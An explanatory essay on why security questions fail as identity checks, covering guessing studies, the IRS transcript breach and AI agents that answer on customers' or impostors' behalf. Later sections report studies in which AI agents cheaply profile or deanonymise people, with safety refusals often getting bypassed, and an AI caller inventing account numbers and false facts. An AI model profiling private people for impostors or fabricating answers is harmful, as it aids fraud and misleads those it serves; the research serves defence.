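# Why security questions fail when the one answering is an AI, and what can replace them

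## What a security question is meant to prove

A security question is a question about a person's life that a bank, government office or website uses to check identity. In the familiar case, someone phones a bank to change the address on an account, and the employee first asks for the customer's mother's maiden name. If the caller gives the name on file, the call goes ahead. The employee, who has not seen the caller or any document, assumes that only the customer would know the name and concludes that the caller is the customer.

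David Lott, a payments-risk specialist, spelled out the same assumption in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Still Effective?* (2013). The method, which the industry calls knowledge-based authentication, is old. According to Jezebel's *Your mother's maiden name has been a 'security question' since 1882*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin traced the maiden-name question to an 1882 work on coding telegrams by Frank Miller, a Californian banker. In 1925 a bank in London, Ontario, had new depositors add their mother's maiden name to their specimen signature, to stop strangers cashing cheques. A correspondent's report, archived by Papers Past as *Bank Plans to Stop Cashing of Cheques by Unauthorised People*, passed on the view that the system was nearly "burglar-proof".

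The *claimant* is anyone or anything that asks a service to accept that it is a certain person or acts for one. The *service* is the organisation that checks the claim. The *principal* is the person whose account or authority is at stake, and an *impostor* is a claimant who acts without the principal's authority. In the phone call, the claimant is the caller, and the bank has to decide whether the caller is the principal.

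### Evidence and error

Claimants can offer three kinds of evidence, called factors. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the identity rules for federal online services from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists them as something you know (a password), something you have (a device containing a cryptographic key) and something you are (a fingerprint). A mother's maiden name is something you know. A PIN and a password together still make one factor because both are things you know. Lott made the same point about security questions, since a bank that asks several still collects only one kind of evidence. An impostor who has bought a file on the principal probably has the answers to all the bank's questions.

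NIST also requires that whatever a claimant uses to log in contain a secret, and it does not accept security questions as one. It withdrew them mainly because the answers are often "private but not secret", as it explained in *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, a set of notes to an earlier edition. Most people do not broadcast their mother's maiden name, but aunts and old schoolfriends know it, and public records contain it. A face is not a secret either, so NIST allows a biometric (a bodily or behavioural trait that a machine can match) only alongside a physical device.

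A check can fail by letting an impostor in, which is a *false acceptance*, or by turning away someone entitled to enter, which is a *false rejection*. In an example from the NIST notes, a customer who registered "Central High" as a school may later answer "Central High School" or "Central HS". A service that requires an exact match will reject this customer. Accepting near misses avoids that but gives a guesser more ways to be right. It also often requires storing the answers in readable form, where a thief can use them, because the usual scrambling of stored passwords only works for exact matches.

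The two error rates determine how strongly a right answer indicates that the caller is the principal. Let *a* be the probability that an impostor answers correctly and *r* the probability that the principal fails. A right answer multiplies the odds that the caller is the principal by (1 − *r*)/*a*. Suppose principals succeed 80 per cent of the time and impostors 10 per cent, which makes the multiplier 8. On a line where 99 callers in 100 are genuine, a right answer raises the odds from 99 to 1 to 792 to 1. On a password-reset line that fraudsters target, where perhaps half the callers are impostors, a right answer raises the odds only to 8 to 1, so one accepted caller in nine is an impostor. If impostors answer correctly as often as principals do, the multiplier is 1 and the bank learns nothing by asking.

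### Fixed and generated questions

A *fixed*, or static, question is one the customer normally answers in advance. When opening the account, the customer picks the question from a list, or on some sites writes one, and the service stores the answer. Lott noted that services fall back on these questions most often when someone has forgotten a password, so a correct answer often lets a person in without the password, and the question can be weaker protection than the password itself.

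The service writes a *generated*, or dynamic, question at the time of the check, using records about the person. The question is generally multiple choice, such as "Which of these is a previous address of yours?" *What Is KBA (Knowledge-Based Authentication)?* (Porter, 2026), an explainer for the call-centre trade, gives other examples, such as the amount of a car loan in 2018 or the bank that issued a mortgage. Credit bureaus sell such questions. TransUnion's *Knowledge-Based Verification* draws on credit and public data, and its clients can add decoy questions and set how long a consumer may take to answer.

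Government agencies have bought the same service. *Data Protection* (2019), a US Government Accountability Office audit of six federal agencies, described how agencies had credit bureaus question applicants about their own credit files, on the assumption that only the true owner of an identity would know the answers. An applicant who answered correctly counted as verified. The Social Security Administration used this technique to decide who could open an online account showing the status of benefit claims.

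Fixed and generated questions are both called security questions, but they support different conclusions. A right answer to a fixed question links the caller to whoever set up the account, even if that person gave a false name. A right answer to a generated question links the caller to a file that somebody else compiled, and can work even when the service has no history with the person. NIST treats these as separate tasks. The authentication volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same one who came before. The enrolment volume (2025) covers identity verification, which has to link a claimed identity to the living applicant. NIST now rejects security questions for both tasks, but lets the organisation that runs enrolment keep them as part of its fraud management.

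Designers of either sort of question face what Lott called a balancing act, because the real customer has to be able to remember the answer but an outsider must not be able to find it in public databases or on social media. Generated questions still have this problem. The amount of an old car loan is harder to look up than a pet's name, but the borrower may well have forgotten it.

### Identity, personhood and authority

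When the bank's employee hears the right name and carries on, that one answer has settled the claimant's identity (which person this is), personhood (whether it is a person at all), and authority (whether this claimant may do this particular thing).

Asking for a mother's maiden name directly tests only identity. A correct answer also implied personhood, because for most of the history of telephone banking only a human could hold the conversation. It implied authority too, because account holders may generally do as they please with their own accounts. Even without AI, one of the three can be present without another. A daughter with power of attorney has authority over her father's account but is not her father. An employee may prove who she is beyond doubt but have no right to approve a payment above her limit. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out software, doesn't identify the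 person who solved it.

Official standards contain the same shortcut. NIST's guidelines define a claimant as a person, and use "person" only for natural persons, so a service that follows them assumes that a human is on the other end. NIST says the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to a service's programming interfaces on someone's behalf. Its *Glossary* defines authorising as deciding to grant access, typically through an automated evaluation of the subject's attributes. That model suits a customer who logs in to a personal account, but it is a poor fit for software acting for the customer, because the software's authority depends on what the customer has permitted, which the software's own attributes do not determine. The usual proposal for filling this gap is delegation, an explicit grant of limited authority to an agent that identifies itself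 as an agent.

### The four claimants

Once software can place calls and fill in forms, a service can meet four kinds of claimant: the principal in person, the principal's *authorised agent*, a human impostor with a stolen file, and an AI agent sent by the impostor with the same file. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, and an authorised agent is an AI agent that the principal has asked to act.

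| Claimant | Is it the principal? | Is it a person? | Does it have authority? | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Principal's authorised agent | No | No | Yes, as far as the principal allowed | Accept, within those limits |
| Human impostor | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Impostor's AI agent | No | No | No | Refuse |

Authority is the only one of the three middle columns that matches the right outcome in every row. A perfect test of identity would reject the authorised agent, which is a false rejection unless the service's own terms exclude agents. A perfect test of personhood would also reject the agent, and it would admit the human impostor. Services have used identity and personhood as stand-ins for authority, which worked tolerably while the cases in the second and fourth rows of the table did not occur.

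Security questions sort claimants by who knows the answers. The principal passes if they remember them, the authorised agent passes if the principal has shared them, and either impostor passes with a good enough file on the principal. Porter tells of a major US bank that took a call from an AI agent negotiating a debt for a genuine customer. The bank's employee had no policy for such calls, went through the standard questions and completed the deal. The bank realised only afterwards that it had been negotiating with software. Porter does not name the bank, so the story is little more than an illustration. The outcome was right because the customer had authorised the call, but nobody at the bank had established that, and a criminal's agent with the same answers would have sounded no different.

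Temoshok and colleagues state that NIST's levels of protection address the theft of credentials and do not aim to stop subscribers from willingly disclosing their own secrets, which very few technical controls can detect or prevent. They make subscribers responsible for not sharing, but people share anyway. A husband who rings the gas company with his wife's account details and her permission is in much the same position as an authorised agent, and companies have tolerated such calls for decades. Unlike him, software can make thousands of these calls.

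### What each scheme rests on

A security question relies on the principal remembering an answer that nobody else knows. Impostors fail because they lack the facts, so secrecy matters more than the limits of recall. Porter argues instead that the method worked because human memory is poor. On this account, people forget, hesitate and cannot consult a database in the middle of a call, which makes the information harder to fake. An impostor working from memory might stumble over a stranger's old addresses, but a human impostor can read from a sheet of paper. The principal's own forgetfulness causes false rejections without keeping impostors out.

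A CAPTCHA tests perception and skill with a task that people find easy and software is supposed to find hard, such as reading distorted letters or finding the traffic lights in a photograph. The solver needs no private knowledge and the service needs no record of the solver, so a CAPTCHA is meant to show that the solver is human, not who they are. It also relies on software being worse than people at the task, and software can catch up without anyone stealing a secret.

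Behavioural biometrics rely on habits of movement and speech. NIST's examples of behavioural characteristics include keystroke rhythm, typing speed, the angle at which someone holds a phone, screen pressure and mouse movements. A service can compare these habits with a stored profile of the principal, which tests identity, or check only whether they look human, which tests personhood. People don't consciously recall their typing rhythm, and it is hardly a secret, since any website they type into could record it. Habits also vary from day to day, so the service has to decide how close a match must be. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

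Only security questions are strictly about memory, but in practice the schemes overlap. Lott suggested that institutions time the answers to generated questions, count the misses and score the whole session for signs of fraud. A service that does this is judging behaviour as well as recall. Call-centre staff also judge behaviour. According to Porter, a caller who answers too quickly or too perfectly may arouse suspicion. That suspicion can catch a fraudster reading from a script, but it can also count against a careful customer who has the paperwork at hand.

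## How security questions performed against human impostors

The strength of a right answer as evidence of identity depends on how often impostors get it right and how often principals get it wrong. Researchers have studied both since the late 1980s. Reeder and Schechter (2011), two Microsoft researchers, wrote in *When the Password Doesn't Work* that the early results gave websites little reason to rely on a single question. Many websites did so anyway, and by 2008 the four most popular webmail providers (AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo) all used personal questions to let people reset forgotten passwords.

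In September 2008 an intruder got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president. One of her security questions asked where she had met her husband, and the intruder used public information to guess "Wasilla High School". Webmail accounts are especially valuable to impostors because other websites send password-reset links there, so one right answer can open several accounts.

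### Guesses by acquaintances

Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the questions the four providers used. They had participants answer the questions, then asked the participants' acquaintances to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom participants would not have trusted with their webmail password correctly guessed 17 per cent of the answers. Participants forgot 20 per cent of their own answers within six months.

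With these figures, the multiplier from the previous section is 0.80 divided by 0.17, or about 4.7. If half the people trying to reset passwords were prying acquaintances, more than one in six of those who succeeded would be impostors.

Some questions did much worse than the average. *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* (2009), a press account of the study, reported that 45 per cent of untrusted acquaintances knew where the participant was born and 40 per cent knew a pet's name. Acquaintances whom the participants trusted guessed right 28 per cent of the time. The study had 130 participants, but New Scientist, as quoted by Science 2.0, reported that the guessers were acquaintances of only 32 webmail users, so the figures for single questions are rough.

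A stranger could also sometimes succeed by trying common answers. Schechter and colleagues tried the answers most popular among the other participants and found that five attempts were enough to guess correctly for 13 per cent of the targets. They attributed this partly to the participants coming from the same area, which probably also explains why the five most common guesses matched 57 per cent of answers about favourite sports teams.

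Reeder and Schechter later broke the results down by question. For half the questions, at least 20 per cent of users forgot their answers within six months. For half, an untrusted acquaintance could guess the answer at least 15 per cent of the time, and for a third, guessing popular answers worked as often. Some people could not answer certain questions because, for instance, they had never owned a pet or did not know their library card number. Every question failed at least 9 per cent of users in one of these ways, and Reeder and Schechter judged none reliable and secure enough to use alone.

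Some websites let users write their own questions, hoping that these would be more personal and harder to guess, but they turned out no better. One study participant's question was "What color are my eyes?" According to Dark Reading's *Study: 'Secret Security Questions' Can Be Guessed By Insiders*, strangers could answer user-written questions 15 per cent of the time within five attempts. Reeder and Schechter did not find this surprising. A good question needs a fact that the user will remember for years, that no acquaintance knows, that nobody can look up and that few other people share, and most people have never had to consider all of those requirements at once.

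### Google's records

The 2009 sample was too small and too local to show how often people across a whole population give the same answer. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) used Google's own records to analyse hundreds of millions of answers that users had registered and millions of attempts to recover accounts. Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues put the number of recovery claims at about 11 million, all from 2013, in the slides for their conference talk.

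The researchers had enough answers to calculate how often a guesser would succeed by trying the most common ones in order. *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), a post on Google's security blog, gave results for particular questions and languages. Guessing "pizza" as an English speaker's favourite food would be right 19.7 per cent of the time. With ten guesses, a guesser would find an Arabic speaker's first teacher's name 24 per cent of the time and a Spanish speaker's father's middle name 21 per cent of the time. For Korean speakers, ten guesses would find the city of birth 39 per cent of the time and the favourite food 43 per cent of the time. A question can be fairly safe in one country and weak in another because the range of likely names, cities and dishes differs.

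These percentages are not rates of successful break-ins, because most companies limit the number of attempts and Google required more than a right answer before handing over an account. But an impostor could have learned the common answers without Google's records. The researchers used a crowdsourcing service to ask 1,000 people two of the same questions, and the answers matched the real distribution closely enough for effective guessing. The survey took less than a day and cost $100.

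When a security question asked English speakers for their frequent flyer number, a single guess would have succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time, according to a 2016 summary of the paper, also titled *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*. The rate should have been close to zero, because no two customers of an airline have the same number. Many users had probably made up the same false number instead of entering their real one.

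In a survey by Bonneau and colleagues, 37 per cent of users who admitted to giving false answers said they had done so to make the answers harder to guess. (Bursztein and Caron's post overstates this as 37 per cent of all people.) Another 15 per cent wanted an answer that was easier to remember, according to a report on the paper by Sophos, a security company. But people made up answers in predictable ways, which helped guessers, and later had more trouble remembering them than true ones.

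Six years before Google published its results, the Science 2.0 post advised readers to treat the answer as a second password and give the bank a nonsense phrase instead of a real maiden name. This is good advice for someone who invents an unusual phrase and writes it down. Google's data suggest that most people who gave false answers did neither.

Even honest users had trouble answering their own questions. In the recovery claims, 40 per cent of English-speaking users in the United States could not give their answer when they needed it. In France, only 44 per cent of attempts by French speakers succeeded. The same American users entered a reset code successfully more than 80 per cent of the time when Google sent it by text message, and nearly 75 per cent of the time when it came by email.

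Users also forgot their answers, at a rate that depended on the question. According to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*, users could name the favourite food they had registered 74 per cent of the time after a month, 53 per cent after three months and 47 per cent after a year. Tastes also change, so a person who registered "pizza" may honestly answer "sushi" a year later. People remembered names and places for longer.

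### Easy to remember, easy to guess

People remember facts that they use often, that their family also knows, or that come from a short list of possibilities, such as popular dishes. These are also the easiest facts for an outsider to guess or find. A library card number has a huge range of possible values and no relative is likely to know it, but only 22 per cent of Google users recalled theirs. Schechter and colleagues found the same pattern in 2009, and also found that users tended not to pick the harder questions. The table shows both sides of this trade-off, using Google's figures.

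| Question | Owners who recalled their answer | Success of a guesser trying common answers |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% in ten guesses |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% in ten guesses |
| Both of these together | 59% | 1% in ten guesses |
| Favourite food | 74% after a month, 47% after a year | 19.7% in one guess |
| Frequent flyer number | 9% | 4.2% in one guess |

City of birth is less secure than the table suggests. It has the best recall and a fairly low guess rate, but that rate is for guesses by strangers. In the 2009 study, nearly half of the untrusted acquaintances knew the participant's birthplace, and the Korean figures show that even strangers guess well where births are concentrated in a few cities.

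Asking for both city of birth and father's middle name makes a stranger's task much harder. The multiplier is about 11 for city of birth alone, 5 for father's middle name alone and 59 for the pair, and 59 counts as strong evidence by the standards of the method. But 41 per cent of owners would fail at least one of the two questions. People usually face these questions because they have forgotten a password, and those who fail may have no other way back into the account. Google calculated the combined figures to illustrate the problem and never asked users more than one question.

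Reeder and Schechter suggested several repairs. A website can refuse a question if the user's answer is too popular, for instance if more than one user in 500 has given it. It can ask more questions than it needs and accept a subset of right answers, though this soon becomes tedious. A preference-based scheme by Markus Jakobsson and colleagues needed 15 questions every time. A website can also give the user a printed list of random codes, which no friend can guess, but this no longer relies on personal knowledge. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it was "next to impossible to find secret questions that are both secure and memorable", but saw some remaining use for the questions in combination with other signals.

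The calculation for the pair of questions also assumes that the impostor has to guess. An impostor with a record of the principal's birthplace and parents can answer both correctly, and the multiplier then falls to 1 or below.

### When the impostor has the file

Questions generated from a person's records avoid some of these problems. Users cannot register false answers, and a list of common answers is little help in guessing the size of someone's car payment. But other people can obtain those records.

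The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learned this through Get Transcript, an online service it launched in January 2014 to let taxpayers view and download records of their past returns. According to the IRS's question-and-answer page *Get Transcript*, applicants first entered a Social Security number, date of birth, filing status and street address. They then had to answer several "out of wallet" questions, so called because a stolen wallet would not contain the answers. The IRS gave the amount of a car payment as an example.

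On 26 May 2015 the IRS (2015) announced that criminals had passed this check on about 100,000 accounts. They gave the right answers using taxpayers' details obtained elsewhere, and did not break into the agency's main computer systems. The IRS called the effort sophisticated and shut the online service down.

The count grew as investigators looked further back. In August, the IRS (2015) reported that about 114,000 attempts in the first wave had succeeded and 111,000 had failed at the last step. It had also found about 220,000 more suspect attempts that succeeded and 170,000 that failed. After a nine-month investigation by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the IRS (2016) added about 390,000 accounts that may have been accessed and 295,000 unsuccessful attempts. In total, that is about 724,000 possible successes in 1.3 million attempts.

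The total is an upper limit because investigators looked for email addresses that had tried to open several accounts, and some of these may have belonged to relatives, tax preparers or lenders with a legitimate reason. The first wave is the firmest evidence, and about half of its attempts succeeded. Even if every genuine taxpayer had passed the check, passing it would only have roughly doubled the odds that an applicant was genuine.

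Most people who passed were genuine because most applicants were. Taxpayers downloaded about 23 million transcripts in the 2015 filing season, and the IRS described the affected accounts as a small fraction. The low share of fraud is little evidence that the questions worked, since they stopped only about half of the impostors. The IRS believed some of the criminals were collecting data to file false tax returns the following year.

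The IRS offered the affected taxpayers a year of free identity-theft protection from Equifax, one of the large credit bureaus. In 2017 Equifax suffered a major data breach. GAO warned in its audit that criminals could use the stolen data to answer questions drawn from credit files, though it did not report a case in which this had happened. A thief who copies a bureau's files also has the answers to its questions, and customers cannot replace those answers as they would a password, because the answers are facts such as the size of a past loan.

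### The rules since 2025, and who follows them

NIST responded to this risk in 2017 with guidance that GAO interpreted as effectively barring agencies from using such questions for sensitive applications. In the July 2025 edition, NIST explicitly states that organisations "SHALL NOT" use knowledge-based methods for identity verification. They must use other evidence, such as a code sent to the applicant or a comparison of faces.

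In the authentication volume, NIST also forbids services from prompting people to use security questions when they choose a password, giving the name of a first pet as its example. Websites have often collected answers to fixed questions at that point. NIST also forbids password hints that a person can see without logging in.

These NIST rules bind US federal agencies, except in national security systems, whether an agency checks identities itself or uses an outside company. Other organisations can choose whether to adopt them, so a bank, phone company or webmail provider that still asks for a mother's maiden name is not breaking a NIST rule.

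Federal agencies have been slow to drop credit-file questions. When GAO reported in 2019, the IRS and the General Services Administration, which runs the government's shared login service, had stopped using them. The Department of Veterans Affairs still used them for some people. The Social Security Administration and the Postal Service intended to cut back but had no specific plans, and the agency that runs Medicare had no plans to stop. Officials cited cost and noted that some applicants have no mobile phone to use for the alternatives.

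GAO has since marked all its recommendations as implemented. The Postal Service introduced a new check without such questions for Informed Delivery, one of its online services. The Social Security Administration, the veterans' department and the Medicare agency met GAO's recommendations by producing plans to "move towards eliminating" the questions, so they may still be asking them.

Outside government, the evidence on how widely security questions were used in 2025 and 2026 is mostly anecdotal. By 2015, Google kept them as a last resort for people it could not reach by text message or a second email address. Call centres have continued to use them, and the bank employee in Porter's story from the previous section had a standard set to go through. Authsignal, which sells login technology, has described companies that protect the login page with modern methods but fall back on a question about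 a first pet when a customer loses a phone. *Your Security Questions Are Already on the Internet*, a post by the security company Abnormal, makes a similar complaint about account recovery. Neither company gives figures and both sell an alternative, so their accounts are better evidence that companies still use security questions than of how many do.

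## What changes when an AI gives the answers

A customer who wants an AI agent to phone a company has to give it the answers the company is likely to ask for, such as the account number, the date of birth and the name of a first pet. The agent can then pass the same check as the customer, so the employee can't tell from a correct answer who is calling.

### The customer's own agent

Porter's story of the unnamed US bank fits this description exactly. Other cases are easier to check, and the practice is older than today's AI models. In 2016 a start-up called Trim released a bot that argued with Comcast, the US cable company, over customers' bills. Fortune (2016) reported that users first filled in their Comcast account details, because the bot would have to give them to the company's representative. About 200 people used it in the first week or so of testing. It lowered the bill 70 per cent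 of the time, by an average of $10.

The best-known case with a named bank is in dispute. Joshua Browder, founder of the consumer-service company DoNotPay, posted a video in which a tool phoned Wells Fargo with an AI copy of his voice and asked for a refund of wire-transfer fees. According to Motherboard, the bot gave his first and last name when the employee asked, and it got the refund. Wells Fargo checked its recordings and said the call had not happened the way the video presented it. Browder said he had cut only his account number from the start of the clip. If he is right, the bot got the refund by giving a name and an account number, both of which he had supplied.

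Ordinary consumers can now buy this kind of help. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes an agent that phones businesses for paying subscribers, using temporary numbers. It works through phone menus, waits on hold and negotiates bills. The terms of service make subscribers legally responsible for the calls, including compliance with recording and robocall laws. This establishes who is to blame if a call goes wrong, but it doesn't help the employee who answers verify the caller, because an impostor can subscribe too.

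Some vendors expect the agent to handle the security check. KallyAI, which sells a calling assistant, lists "PIN or security answers for account verification" among the details needed for a call to a cable company. Pine AI, a competitor, says its agent instead sets up a three-way call with the customer when a company wants to confirm identity. The customer then answers the questions, so the check works about as well as it did before. It still doesn't show that the agent is authorised, because an impostor could join the call and read the answers from a file.

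The strongest evidence that customers share their secrets with agents comes from online banking. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that unvetted AI agents were getting into US bank accounts, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and others were racing to contain the risk. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills explained that in many cases customers had given an agent their username or password, against the bank's terms of service. These cases involve website passwords rather than questions over the phone, but customers know and can pass on the answers to both. The banks noticed the agents, presumably from other signs, since a correct password looks the same whoever enters it. A panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks built their fraud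 and identity defences for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own credentials.

### What an impostor's agent can find out

An impostor's agent has no customer to brief it, so it has to get the facts elsewhere. Stolen records can supply them, as the IRS learned in 2015. Two 2026 studies measured how much an agent can also gather from the open web and how much that costs.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that compiles a profile of a person from public sources. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists, giving it only each person's full name and main affiliation. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person. Human reviewers checked every fact and found 93 per cent correct. Three doctoral students doing the same task found about 15 facts per person, all correct, in a little over 18 minutes.

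The paper's summary reports over 90 per cent accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but those figures come from different runs. The run that Chen and colleagues priced at under $3 used Gemini and took about 21 minutes per person. A run with OpenAI's GPT-4o took just over five minutes and was 92 per cent accurate, but found fewer facts (about 70). The extra quarter of an hour hardly matters to an impostor. The Gemini model was a March 2025 preview, and later models are stronger.

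An unusual amount of information about computer scientists is public, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. The agent took six minutes per person and found about 68 facts on each, 92 per cent of which the volunteers confirmed. For one volunteer, it inferred the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, although no single source contained either.

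In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on a different task, identifying the real person behind an online account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had an agent work out who each user was. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer in most of the remaining cases. It cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

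These users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. For ethical reasons, they did not test the agent on forum users who were trying to hide. Their closest test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists, apparently correctly, though the researchers could not confirm the matches with certainty.

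An impostor who phones a bank already knows the customer's name. People write about their families, schools and pets under pseudonyms, so linking a pseudonymous account to that name gives the impostor those details too. Lermen and colleagues also study the search an impostor would need, which starts from a known person and looks for that person's pseudonymous account.

Chen and colleagues counted correct facts and Lermen and colleagues counted correct identities, but neither team asked anyone a security question or tried to get into an account. A profile with 96 facts may still lack the one the bank asks about, and it is more likely to contain the answers to some questions than to others. Across the four models Chen and colleagues tried, an average of 94 per cent of the facts about relationships were correct, as were 87 per cent of those about locations, including past addresses, and 86 per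 cent of those about education. Fixed questions often ask for such facts, although the relationships category also includes colleagues and friends. The agent found almost nothing about people's finances or health.

The agent's low price may matter more than its accuracy. Lermen and colleagues point out that it relies on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, so the main change is in cost. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain that criminals have had to choose between a careful attack on one valuable target and a crude attack on millions of people, because tailoring an attack takes human labour. Language models do this work cheaply, so a criminal could tailor attacks to people who were never worth the trouble. At the pace of Chen's doctoral students, profiling 1,000 people would take about 300 hours of skilled work. The agent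 would do it for less than $3,000, at under $3 per person.

### What a right answer is worth

A correct answer multiplies the odds that a claimant is genuine by the chance that a genuine claimant answers correctly, divided by the chance that an impostor does. Suppose genuine claimants answer correctly 60 per cent of the time, about as often as Google's American users remembered their answers, and impostors do so 20 per cent of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If half of all claimants are impostors, three in four of those who answer correctly are genuine.

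If the impostors use agents with good files and answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, the multiplier is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, so a right answer makes it *less* likely that the caller is genuine. Out of 100 principals and 100 impostors, the service lets in 60 principals and 90 impostors. It turns away 40 principals and 10 impostors, so four out of five callers who fail the check are genuine.

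Both calculations assume that the principal calls in person. An authorised agent that has been given the answers should get nearly all of them right, say 95 per cent, and get the rest wrong because of missing details or misheard questions. The table shows the four combinations. All the probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often an AI agent passes a bank's questions.

| Genuine claimant (chance of a right answer) | Impostor (chance of a right answer) | Effect of a right answer on the odds | Genuine share of those who pass, if half of claimants are impostors |
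|---|---|---|---|
| Principal in person (0.6) | Person with little information (0.2) | × 3 | 75% |
| Principal in person (0.6) | Agent with a good file (0.9) | × 0.67 | 40% |
| Authorised agent (0.95) | Person with little information (0.2) | × 4.75 | 83% |
| Authorised agent (0.95) | Agent with a good file (0.9) | × 1.06 | 51% |

When the customer and an impostor each have an AI agent, a right answer gives the service almost no evidence of which one an agent works for. Even five right answers would multiply the odds that it works for the customer by only 1.3, and that assumes the answers are independent, which answers from a single file are not.

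Software also does better than people on a long list of questions. With the same assumptions, a principal who relies on memory would get all five right about 8 per cent of the time, and an authorised agent about 77 per cent. A perfect score is therefore about ten times as likely from software as from an unaided person. But a customer with a folder of old statements could score just as well, and a perfect score doesn't show whose software is calling.

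### Did the questions work because people forget?

The calculation above suggests that perfect recall alone does not break the check, which counts against Porter's view that security questions relied on the limits of human memory. If the principal's chance of a right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.95 and the impostor's stays at 0.2, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.75. The question becomes more informative because the service turns away fewer genuine callers and admits no more impostors. The check collapses only when the impostor's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.9. That depends on what the impostor has found out, since an agent with a flawless memory but no information would still have to guess.

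Forgetting mostly harms honest customers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a first-person account by a customer who phoned to get a new card. The customer recognised none of the companies the employee read out and chose "none of these", which the computer marked as wrong. The customer pointed out that the card was going to the billing address and that other details had already matched, but the employee could not issue it without a further check. The customer may have forgotten a company or the record may have been wrong, and the service had no way to tell which.

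Impostors already had little need for a perfect memory. The criminals who got into the IRS's transcript service typed their answers into a web form and could consult as many notes as they liked.

Porter's argument about how fast software can look things up is stronger. Some services limit the time for an answer, and a human impostor with a thick but badly organised file might take too long to find the size of an old car loan. An agent could search the same file in a moment. This gives impostors a new advantage, but mainly on unexpected questions with a short deadline. Genuine customers who have to fetch their loan papers also run out of time on those questions.

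Hesitation was a weak clue to fraud even before AI, since honest customers and nervous fraudsters both pause. It is no better for detecting software. Porter describes AI callers as fluent and instant, and Pine AI says that some companies, including T-Mobile, train staff to listen for a lack of natural hesitation. But in the Wells Fargo video, the bot left long, awkward pauses before it replied. The journalist Evan Ratliff had the same problem when he used an AI copy of his voice to make phone calls, as he recounts in Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024). A therapist who had not been told about the copy noticed little wrong in the first half of the session. As the odd delivery and delays added up, she wondered whether he was an anxious person typing his answers for a machine to read aloud. Methods that analyse the sound of a voice may do better than an employee's ear, but even a reliable one would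 show only that the caller is software, and the customer may have sent it.

Services already let people rely on software instead of memory. NIST's 2025 guidelines on authentication require services to allow password managers, programs that store passwords and fill them in. Services don't treat a login as suspect just because the customer did not recall the password. Password managers make passwords safer because they can store long random strings that are too hard for people to remember or for outsiders to guess.

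Security questions would still work if customers registered a nonsense phrase as the answer, as they have long been advised to do, and kept it in a password manager. An agent with the phrase would pass, and an impostor's agent without it would fail even if it had the customer's complete and accurate life history. But the phrase has the main weakness of a password, which is that anyone who has it can do everything the customer can. If the customer gives it to an agent, the bank still can't tell that an agent is calling or what the customer has allowed it to do.

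### Refusals, mistakes and private facts

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, and a model that refused to profile people would leave an impostor with the older, slower methods. Chen and colleagues found that refusals were unreliable. Of the five models they tested without web access, three refused at least 70 per cent of requests. With web access, the same three refused none in ordinary use, although Gemini's separate research mode refused them all. Chen's own profiling agent met refusals in 3 to 30 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Adding an explicit instruction not to help profile private individuals had no effect at nearly every stage of the work, and the highest refusal rate it achieved was 7 per cent, for one model at one stage.

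In Lermen and colleagues' test on the scientists' interviews, the agent refused or gave no answer in 22 of 33 cases. The paper counts refusals and failures to find an answer together, so it is unclear how many of these cases were due to safety training. Refusals may well deter casual snoops, but they offer less protection against an organised fraudster, who can try several models and needs only one that complies.

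Agents also make mistakes. Ratliff first set up his AI caller with no personal information and told it to raise a problem with whatever company it was calling. When a company asked for an account number, it gave 123456789. When the company said it had no such account, it tried 987654321. Even after he gave it a biography of himself, it falsely told the therapist that a previous therapist had noted a tendency to perfectionism. Ratliff was using 2024 models, and current ones are much better, but an agent that fills gaps with plausible inventions is a poor choice for answering security questions.

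These mistakes hurt a customer more than a criminal. If an authorised agent invents an answer, the service may lock the account, and the customer has to sort it out. An impostor with a list of targets can move on to the next one. Carlini and colleagues argue that, for attacks in general, if one attempt in ten fails because the model made something up, the attacker's expected return falls by only about a tenth. In the profiles that Chen and colleagues built with Gemini, about one fact in 14 was wrong, so some of an impostor's calls would fail, but the scheme would still work.

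The most serious objection is that many facts are not on the open web. Generated questions ask about loan amounts, lenders and balances, and Chen's agent found almost no financial information. A service that asks only such questions would probably stop an impostor whose agent was limited to public sources. But an impostor with stolen records can still answer them, as the criminals did at the IRS.

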